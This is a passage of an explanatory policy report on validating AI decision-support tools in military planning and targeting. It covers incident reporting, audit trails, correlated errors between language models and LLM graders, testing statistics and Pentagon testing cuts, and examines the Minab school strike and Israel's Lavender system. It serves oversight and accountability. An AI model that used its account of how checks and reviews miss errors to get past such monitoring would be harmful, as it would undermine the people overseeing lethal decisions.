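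The House defence bill would create something similar for military AI. A May 2026 subcommittee text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would make the Pentagon require prompt reports of AI incidents to one designated official. These include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would probably fall into the last category. If an incident called for a department-wide response, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. The text would also protect people who report in good faith from retaliation. According to MeriTalk, the program was still in the bill when the full committee approved it.

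Such a program would work well for errors like the brigade's misread abbreviation, because an official who received six similar reports in a week could warn every user of that model. It would still miss errors that nobody notices, including most omissions.

The program would also depend on records that the text does not clearly require. Investigators are to get timely access to "relevant logs", but the section doesn't specify what the logs must contain. Another section requires the Pentagon to set "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" for AI that materially influences decisions on the use of force, including software for operational planning and target development. This requirement would close much of the gap left by Directive 3000.09, but "appropriate" could mean the full record of the bridge plan or only Solomon's three entries. The goal of a third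 section is to make new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, with a registry of version history. If models change that often, records will soon be nearly useless unless they include the version number.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from disclosures and audit trails. The Pentagon has good reason not to publish the log of a targeting decision, which contains the sources and methods behind it, but the same secrecy can protect a command from embarrassment. For example, the Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the strike on the Minab school. The incident program's annual reports to Congress would give counts and trends in unclassified form, but could have a classified annex. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists an amendment, part of a group that the House adopted by voice vote, that would require public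 summaries of the Pentagon's reports on its AI policy "to the maximum extent practicable". Such summaries could show that the number of incidents had doubled, but someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general or a committee investigator, would have to read the record itself to find out whether an officer had opened the engineers' report.

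## Can outputs and systems be validated before and during use?

An audit trail can explain an error after a vehicle has cracked the bridge, but validation is meant to find the error before the vehicle crosses. Staff can check the bridge plan itself, and testers can measure how often the whole system is wrong and in what conditions. The staff can then use those results to judge how much checking the next plan will need.

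### Checking one plan

Software can run several checks on a draft with little help from a reviewer, and each reveals different faults.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A vehicle too heavy for the bridge | A mistake in the engineers' own table |
| No-strike list | A target too close to a listed clinic | A clinic that nobody has listed |
| Simulation | A column that can't finish crossing before dawn | An enemy move that the simulation leaves out |
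| Comparison with current sources | A claim that rests on an old patrol report | A recent report that is false |
| Repeated questioning | A load limit that changes from run to run | An abbreviation that the model misreads every time |
| Second model | A mistake that only one model makes | A mistake that both models make |

A rule for checking a draft plan has to take its figures from a source other than the draft. For example, if the software checks a 55-tonne vehicle against the 60-tonne limit given in the draft, it will pass a plan that should fail under the 40-tonne limit in the engineers' table.

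For a no-strike list, the software measures the distance from the proposed target to each protected site and raises an alarm when:

distance < danger radius + possible error in the target's position + possible error in the site's position

Suppose a mortar bomb is dangerous within 150 metres, and the target's position could be wrong by 20 metres and the clinic's by 30. The alarm should then sound for any target within 200 metres of the clinic. The check works only if the list of protected sites is accurate, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed.

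Simulation works best where the answer depends on physics. Forty vehicles spaced 100 metres apart form a column about 4 kilometres long, so at 20 kilometres an hour the last one reaches a bridge 12 minutes after the first. If a draft plan has the first vehicle arriving five minutes before dawn, most of the column will cross in daylight. Simulating whether the enemy will defend the far bank is much harder. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a literature review which found that few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated unless they rested on physics. A simulated victory may therefore reflect little more than the programmers' assumptions about the enemy.

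The platform can start comparing outputs with current sources by checking dates. For example, it could flag any sentence about enemy positions whose newest source is more than 24 hours old, which would catch "the far bank is clear." Someone would still have to send a drone to find out whether the bank is clear. The check also has to run again before the column moves, because a recent report can become wrong within hours.

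### When a second model agrees

Commands now have several companies' models to choose from, so a staff could use one model to check another's answer. But different models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when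 they came from different companies.

These were general knowledge questions, and most of the models are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports an even higher figure for newer tests in a specialised field, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

A staff also needs to know how often two models are wrong together. Suppose each is right on 90 per cent of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions and would choose the same wrong option on a third of those. An answer on which they agreed would be wrong only 0.4 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the second model fails on 60 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases. Both are then right on 86 per cent of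 questions and share a wrong answer on 3.6 per cent, so:

P(wrong | they agree) = 3.6 / (86 + 3.6) ≈ 4 per cent

That is ten times the rate expected if the errors were independent. But the second model is still useful for flagging possible errors. In this example, the two models disagree on about one question in ten, and a planner who checked only those answers would find 64 per cent of the first model's errors.

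Adding more models may not solve the problem. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best individual model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. The comparison slightly favours the best model, because nobody knows which model that is until the answers have been scored. Even so, if the models' errors had been independent, the vote would probably have beaten each individual model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in an older comparison got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer.

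Two different models that read the same eleven-day-old patrol report will both describe the far bank as clear. A checker is more useful if it does not see the draft and searches for its own documents. The engineers' table, which uses no model, is a better check on the load limit than either model.

### The re-review function in Maven

Palantir has reportedly added an automatic check to Maven since the strike on the school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the check had already caught some anomalies. By this person's account, it goes back over the intelligence behind a target, looks for anything that would disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

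There seems to be no other public evidence that the function works. The claim does not establish how many targets the function has examined, how many of its alarms were false, or whether any of the anomalies would have led to a wrongful strike. It's also unclear whether the function uses a language model. If it does, and a similar model summarised the intelligence in the first place, the two may make the same errors.

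A command could test the function on 100 old target files after planting a disqualifying fact in 50 of them. Suppose it flagged 40 of the faulty files and 5 of the sound ones, a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 real targets were faulty, the function would catch 8 of them but also raise 99 false alarms. Analysts who found nothing wrong in 12 out of 13 flagged files might start to dismiss the flags. The function could still be worth having, since 107 files are far fewer than 1,000, provided that someone has time to examine them properly.

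Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information before the strike, though it isn't clear why. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven now reportedly has a function that flags stale information, so users have more reason to expect warnings and may check dates less carefully themselves.

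### Deciding what the system may do

A test result applies to a particular use, so the command first has to define that use. Probasco and colleagues recommend starting by asking how well defined the system's scope is, whether its data support its conclusions, and how operators understand its outputs. They are wary of LLM products sold as all-purpose assistants, which may identify units, analyse intelligence and draft plans in the same conversation. Without clear limits, users will try tasks that nobody has tested.

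For the brigade, the permitted use might be summarising patrol and engineer reports and drafting movement plans, but not proposing targets or estimating civilian harm. Testers could then collect old reports for which the right answers are known. The mix of tasks should match the staff's actual work, with extra cases to test for rare mistakes that could kill people. Some tests should include reports that contradict each other, and others should ask questions that the documents cannot answer, where the correct output is a statement that the answer is not there. The testers should keep some cases secret so the supplier can't tune the model to them.

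Scoring thousands of answers is tedious, so testers may want to use another LLM to do it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. Testers who use a model as a judge therefore need to compare a sample of its marks with an expert's.

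The next test should include the staff who use the model. A command could give the same mission to staffs working without the model, staffs working with it, and staffs whose drafts contain planted errors, then count the mistakes in their final orders. Testing the model alone would not show whether its mistakes are hard to spot or whether reviewers have stopped looking for them.

Fielding can then proceed in stages. At first the model might draft plans that nobody uses, so testers can compare them with the staff's own. The brigade could next use it for fuel estimates, where mistakes usually do little harm, and later for movement plans. Probasco and colleagues argue that deployment should be reversible. Commanders already tighten or relax the rules for using weapons as a situation changes, and they could restrict a decision-support system in the same way. The paper also recommends formal qualifications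 for operators, frequent or even continuous certification of the units that use these systems, and an AI safety officer in each unit to document incidents. These proposals draw on existing military safety practice, but the paper does not test whether they reduce errors. Still, certifying the unit as well as the software is sensible, because half of a staff may move to new posts within a year.

Once the system is in use, someone has to keep sampling its outputs. Suppose 2 per cent of a headquarters' drafts normally contain a serious error. Each week an officer checks 100 drafts against their sources, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and the command suspends the model for that task if 6 or more are wrong. If the true rate stays at 2 per cent, chance alone will cause a suspension in about 1.5 per cent of weeks, or less than once a year on average. If a new fault raises the rate to 10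 per cent, the first week's sample has a 94 per cent chance of exposing it. If the rate rises to 4 per cent, each sample has a 21 per cent chance of reaching the limit, and detection would take nearly five weeks on average.

### Three thousand clean trials

A system that passes every test may still fail too often. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

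(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 10 per cent, and 300 with a rate as high as 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,750 in total if one fails. At a headquarters that processes 1,000 targets a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure a day on average.

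If an expert takes half an hour to prepare and score each trial, 3,000 trials require 1,500 hours, or about a month's work for nine people. Repeating the trials on another model takes much less work when the answers are simple facts, such as load limits, because software can check them against the correct figures. A whole course of action is harder to score automatically.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers might write 100 questions about each of 30 old reports and count them as 3,000 trials. But a model that misunderstands one report may get many of its questions wrong. Statisticians adjust for this with:

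effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of questions per report, and ρ measures how strongly failures on the same report are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 questions are equivalent to only about 275 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent.

Unrepresentative trials are a bigger problem, and no formula corrects for them. Suppose 1 per cent of real cases involve handwritten reports, the tests contain none, and the model always misreads them. The model could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail in 1 per cent of real cases, ten times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out.

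### Why war gives poor test data

An army can't assume that its next war will look like its last exercise, so past data is a less reliable test of its systems than of a delivery company's route planner. Probasco and colleagues point out that enemies hide their most valuable equipment, which is often rare already, so there are few examples to test on. Some of an army's own units report their positions badly, while a single sensor may flood the system with data from one small area.

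Simulated data can fill some gaps. A simulation of a missile's flight can be accurate, because engineers understand the mechanics and can compare it with real launches. Nobody can run a similar check on a simulation of how a village will react to an occupation. An LLM that does well in such a simulation may only have learned the simulation designers' assumptions about how villagers behave.

In addition, a command often learns late, or never, whether an output was correct. A call to the engineers will settle whether the model got a bridge's load limit right, but if the model wrongly describes a house as a command post, the strike may destroy the evidence, and establishing who lived there may take months. A command also learns little about the targets it rejects. If it strikes 300 of 1,000 proposed targets, it may eventually find out how many of the 300 were genuine, but it will rarely learn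 how many of the other 700 were.

Monitoring tends to cover the errors that are easiest to confirm. A dashboard might show that 99 per cent of place names and load limits are right, while nobody knows the figure for claims about who is inside a building. Commanders may judge the reliability of those claims by the 99 per cent figure, although a model can be much better at copying names than at drawing conclusions from intercepted calls.

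### When earlier results expire

A replacement model can do better on average and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old model fails 50 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one fails 30. If the old model got 12 of those 30 right, and all 12 involve the abbreviation for a battalion, the staff faces an error it has never had to look for. Testers should compare the two models task by task as well as by total score.

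Published results also go out of date. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support their warning about reliability with figures from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Suppliers have since replaced most of those models, so the range is a poor guide to the reliability of the outputs staffs read today.

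The outputs can also change when the model stays the same. If an administrator adds an instruction to keep every brief to one page, the model may start to leave out the dates of reports. New data can change the outputs too. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its components to catalogue their data across all classification levels so that AI could use more of it. The additional data could help the brigade's platform find a newer patrol report, but it could also push the engineers' report out of the handful of passages that the search sends to the model.

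A model may do worse in a new region, where the ground, language and habits are different. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Software that judges opinion from texts in one dialect of Arabic may fail on another. Operators can sometimes see such a decline themselves, but not always.

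Deception is the hardest change to detect, because nothing changes on the command's own side. Once the enemy learns which vehicles the software recognises, it can build decoys, and the test results on file will no longer apply. A command therefore needs to retest the software at set intervals and after certain events, as well as after software updates.

| Trigger | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
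| New model or new standing instructions | Rerun the full set of old tasks before general use |
| New source of data | Test what the search retrieves, then what the model writes |
| Move to another region | Limit use to low-risk drafts until local cases have been scored |
| Too many errors in a weekly sample | Suspend the model for that task |
| Evidence of decoys or planted reports | Require a fresh human check of similar targets |
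| Three months without a full test | Retest with new cases |

These responses are only suggestions, and a unit under attack may have to skip some of them. But a command that chose its triggers in peacetime will at least know when it is relying on results that no longer apply.

### A new model every thirty days

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for "AI model parity", the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also requires monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry add that the strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements unless they are written into law. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the demand for new models within a month. It also called for reliable and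 controllable AI, but named no office and directed no money to ensure this.

Thirty days is enough to rerun a good set of existing tests, but probably too short to write new ones, score long plans by hand and watch several staffs work with the model. The deadline is therefore risky for an office that has not already built its tests. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the defense secretary also wants offices to accept each other's "authority to operate", the approval that lets software run on a military network. This avoids repeating security reviews, but a program that passes one can still misinterpret a patrol report.

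The break with Anthropic increased the work of validation. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. With several suppliers, a command can drop a model that does badly and use another to flag possible errors. But if the eight companies together released 20 suitable models a year, and each needed 1,500 hours of expert testing for a single kind of task, the testing would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time. There also seems to be no public comparison of Claude's performance on Maven with that of its replacements, so outsiders can't tell whether the change raised or lowered the error rate.

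The Pentagon has cut staff at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent office that oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reduction from 126 authorised civilian posts, many of them already vacant, to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people worked there, including 12 from the military, and that the order would leave 46. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, and Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of good systems. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

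GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the cuts at the request of a Senate committee. Military Times reports that the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes 173 as the number before some 90 removals, but the Military Times account fits the earlier totals better. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, sometimes in fields they did not know well. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while building up new units for cyber and space.

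GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it did not identify a case in which this had happened. The findings concern weapons of every kind, so their relevance to language models is indirect. The armed services also have their own testers, who may do much of the testing of planning software. But in GAO's survey of ten AI projects, three offices did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs after deployment, so the reduced size of the central office is still a concern.

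Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the testing office has removed its public reports from its website and put them behind a military log-in. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is a legitimate worry about a report on a missile's blind spots, but a weaker reason to withhold a statement that a system has passed or failed, or that nobody has tested it.

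### The case for learning in use

Hegseth has argued openly for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow testing has drawbacks that rarely appear in a test report. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article, cites a GAO finding that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. A language model would be obsolete long before then. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the 30-day rule but agree that many of the barriers it was meant to overcome should have been removed long ago.

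Delay can also keep a worse model in use. Suppose a headquarters produces 1,000 outputs a day, its current model gets 50 of them wrong and a new one would get 30 wrong. Thirty days of testing would then allow 600 errors that the new model would have avoided. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the new model has a hidden fault, which would add 100 errors a day until someone noticed, and that the test would have found it. The expected cost of skipping the test is:

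0.1 × 100 × days until someone notices

If users notice a fault within 10 days, skipping the test causes 100 errors on average, far fewer than the 600 that result from the delay. The two are equal if users take 60 days to notice. The argument for fast fielding is therefore strong for load limits and fuel estimates, where a mistake soon becomes obvious, but weak for target files, where users may never discover a missing clinic and a single error can kill many people. Giving the new model to one brigade in ten while testing continues would provide some of the benefit with a tenth of the exposure.

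Use can reveal faults that testers miss. During exercises, for example, soldiers noticed that weather affected Maven's image recognition. Testing can also speed up fielding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing early and repeatedly, and that the Pentagon could speed up acquisitions by doing more of the same. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and then work around it.

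There is less evidence that learning in use has made targeting safer. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) cites Airwars' counts of strikes there attributed to American forces, which rose from 64 over the previous two years to 153 over the following two. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. Commanders also loosened the targeting rules and moved approval further down the chain of command in that period, so the figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, likewise claims only that there is no evidence of a benefit.

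Learning from a system in use depends on someone collecting what users find. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was not systematically recording lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in a contract, because its policies did not require it to. The department agreed to change this. Of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, it fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the other one, which was to include in its test plans agreements for getting regular feedback from the people who use the equipment.

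## How did the safeguards fare in Gaza and in the strike on the Minab school?

American forces had been using software from Project Maven for more than eight years when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first hours of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

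The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account comes from satellite images, a few official statements and many unnamed officials. Bloomberg's report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest and relies on people directly involved in the inquiry. CNN has published another based on its own unnamed sources. Both blame an outdated record, but they differ on how much anyone knew about it before the strike.

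### How a school stayed on file as a military site

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises CNN's account, describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dated the dividing wall to the same years. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, which also summarises CNN, adds that images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard. This part of the story is the best established because outsiders can examine such images.

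The rest depends mainly on unnamed sources. Officials told Bloomberg that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Human review therefore found the error at least six years before the strike, but the finding never reached the planners.

CNN's sources describe a second missed chance. Three of them said that the Pentagon's two target databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed checking. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for "expediency" according to two of the sources. The reports don't give the number of records that carried the warning. If hundreds did, the warning would have shown a commander that the list as a whole was risky without singling out the school.

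*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that analysts updated some records, starting with mobile and higher-threat targets, but left fixed sites largely unverified. That order made sense in the last days before a war, since a missile launcher can move overnight. But the building in Minab was a fixed site, and analysts could have corrected its file at any time in the previous decade.

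### From the database to a launch order

Planners entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came up as one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to people involved in the inquiry. Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, cites a former senior defence official on the usual procedure. Specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but nobody necessarily looks at it again until a strike is under consideration. Planners then generate target lists from the database in Maven, and can use an LLM such as Claude to help. They can sort a list by distance, for example, or by the probability of destroying the target, neither of which depends on whether the building is still military.

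Staff used to spend hours drawing up such lists. For the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg and other reports, says the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. CNN's sources also said Pentagon leaders persistently pressed lower-ranking officers to produce targets.

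People still reviewed the list. The process normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the site's military classification reportedly stayed high throughout. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of the warnings. The reviewers may never have seen them, or may have seen them so often that they stopped paying attention. The public reports don't include the name of the officer who approved the strike or how long anyone spent on the file.

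The missiles hit their intended target. The Washington Post (2026) cites several people familiar with the strike who said the school building was on a target list, so a more accurate weapon would have made no difference.

### What the software did and did not do

No published report shows that an LLM caused the error. The record was already wrong by about 2017, years before ChatGPT or Claude existed, so a language model could at most have repeated the mistake or failed to detect it. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the war. An LLM may have handled the Minab file, but no account establishes that one did.

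The reports don't show that a machine made the decision either. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

The best-supported criticism of the software concerns how people used it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. So the software may have worked as specified while its users took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was current.

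It is unclear from the public accounts whether Maven displayed the warnings that the databases reportedly carried. If it dropped them when it imported the records, Palantir's denial would be much harder to defend. If it displayed them, the staff got the warning they expected and commanders overrode it.

Maven may also have contributed by making such a long target list possible. Without it, the staff might have prepared fewer targets and left out a low-priority building. But the administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and staff working by hand might have met that demand by checking each target even less. A similar database failure led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, without any use of AI.

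### The civilian-protection team

The Pentagon expanded its staff for preventing civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. According to SAN, about 200 people once worked on this, about 30 of them at a special centre. ProPublica reports that in 2025 Trump administration officials stalled a wider plan to avoid civilian deaths that was moving towards implementation. Hegseth's cuts removed about 90 per cent of the staff and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. The command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

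Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. The officials involved in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the ten posts alone would not have been enough.

Bloomberg reports that it's unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. There are good reasons to think it might have. Part of the team's job was to map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, which requires sources other than the target record, and this school operated openly. But ten people would have had to cover about a hundred targets each within days. They would probably have started with sites in crowded districts and might never have reached a compound that everyone else was confident was military.

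### Safeguard by safeguard

| Safeguard | Was it present? | Could it have caught the error? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Yes, if CNN's account of the warnings is right | Yes, if a warning had blocked approval until someone checked | What reviewers saw on their screens; how many records carried the warning |
| Output validation | No public sign of an independent check on this site | Very probably, since images showed the change | A log of the images and files that analysts opened |
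| Human review | Yes, at several stages | Only if a reviewer looked beyond the record | Times, edits and objections at each stage |
| Civilian-harm review | No | Perhaps | A blind trial in which former team members review the first-day files |
| Disclosure of AI use | Unknown | Probably not, since the fault lay in the record | The brief that the approving commander received |
| Audit trail | Partly; investigators could trace the record's path | Not before the strike | The inquiry's account of which records existed |
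| Continuous validation | Unknown | Yes, if tests had included outdated records | Test results from before the war |

The information reviewers had mattered more than the number of reviewers. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will assess the attack on that basis. One person with a recent photograph would have been more useful than five more people reading the same file, and the analyst's 2019 note is good evidence that such a check can work. A language model with access to both systems might also have found that note. Maven's new re-review function is meant to find such inconsistencies, though nobody has said which systems it can search.

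### An inquiry without a published report

President Trump first blamed Iran. The CIA had told him that the missile did not look American because its fins seemed too low. Lowell reports that the agency realised its mistake within 24 hours, after seeing video from other angles, but that Trump had already settled on his explanation. Like the analyst's note, the correction did not change the original conclusion.

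*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault by 11 March, and that the department opened a formal inquiry. The department's official position has barely changed since. Spokespeople say that the incident is under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians. According to Airwars, as of June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

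Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that investigators from outside Central Command submitted their findings to the command in April. A US official told Cohen that the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further investigation. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November congressional elections at the earliest. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has published the report since.

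The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the deadline would not begin while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. The delay is also longer than it was after American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The Pentagon released a redacted inquiry into that strike in under seven months. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* notes that 16 service members received administrative punishments over the Kunduz strike.

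Secrecy within the armed forces may be more harmful than the lack of a public report. Cohen's sources said Central Command restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could have learned from them. They also said nobody ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The US official disputed its significance and said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

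A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was used for, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding. The Pentagon has not acknowledged anything as serious, and it declined to comment on the finding.

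If commanders did bypass warnings that the record needed checking, the mission's finding on verification is persuasive. Haste has some justification in war, and planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so they were partly responsible for the shortage of time.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Reporters have described a different problem in Gaza, where reviewers allegedly knew the software made mistakes and had little time or reason to correct them. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software, Lavender, learned the traits of known militants and scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. At one point it had marked as many as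 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The Gospel proposes buildings instead of people, according to Abraham's earlier article, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that this machine had produced 100 in a day. The military says a person must match the Gospel's recommendations with his own identification. There is no public error rate for the Gospel.

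| Subject | What Abraham's sources said about Lavender | What the Israeli military said |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying data | It is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack |
| Review | About 20 seconds a person, mostly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and military directives |
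| Errors | About 10 per cent, from a manual check of several hundred cases | The military does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Permitted harm | Up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

The military's statement about its procedures and the officers' accounts of what happened could both be accurate if officers ignored the procedures under pressure, but outsiders can't examine the files to check. The claim about permitted harm has the best independent support. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024) reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military told the reporters that its rules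 had changed after that day's Hamas attack but that it had continued to act lawfully.

The 10 per cent figure would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, but not everyone marked was necessarily attacked, and nobody has published how many strikes followed from Lavender's scores. The figure may also be too low. The officers who checked the sample presumably used the military's own intelligence, so they would have counted a man as correctly marked if that intelligence was wrong about him too.

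If the account of the review is right, the review could catch very few errors. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. A check that only confirms the target is male would approve nearly all the men among them. If 100 of 1,000 marked people were not militants, and 20 of those 100 were women, the check would remove the 20 women and leave 80 errors among 980 people, reducing the error rate only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

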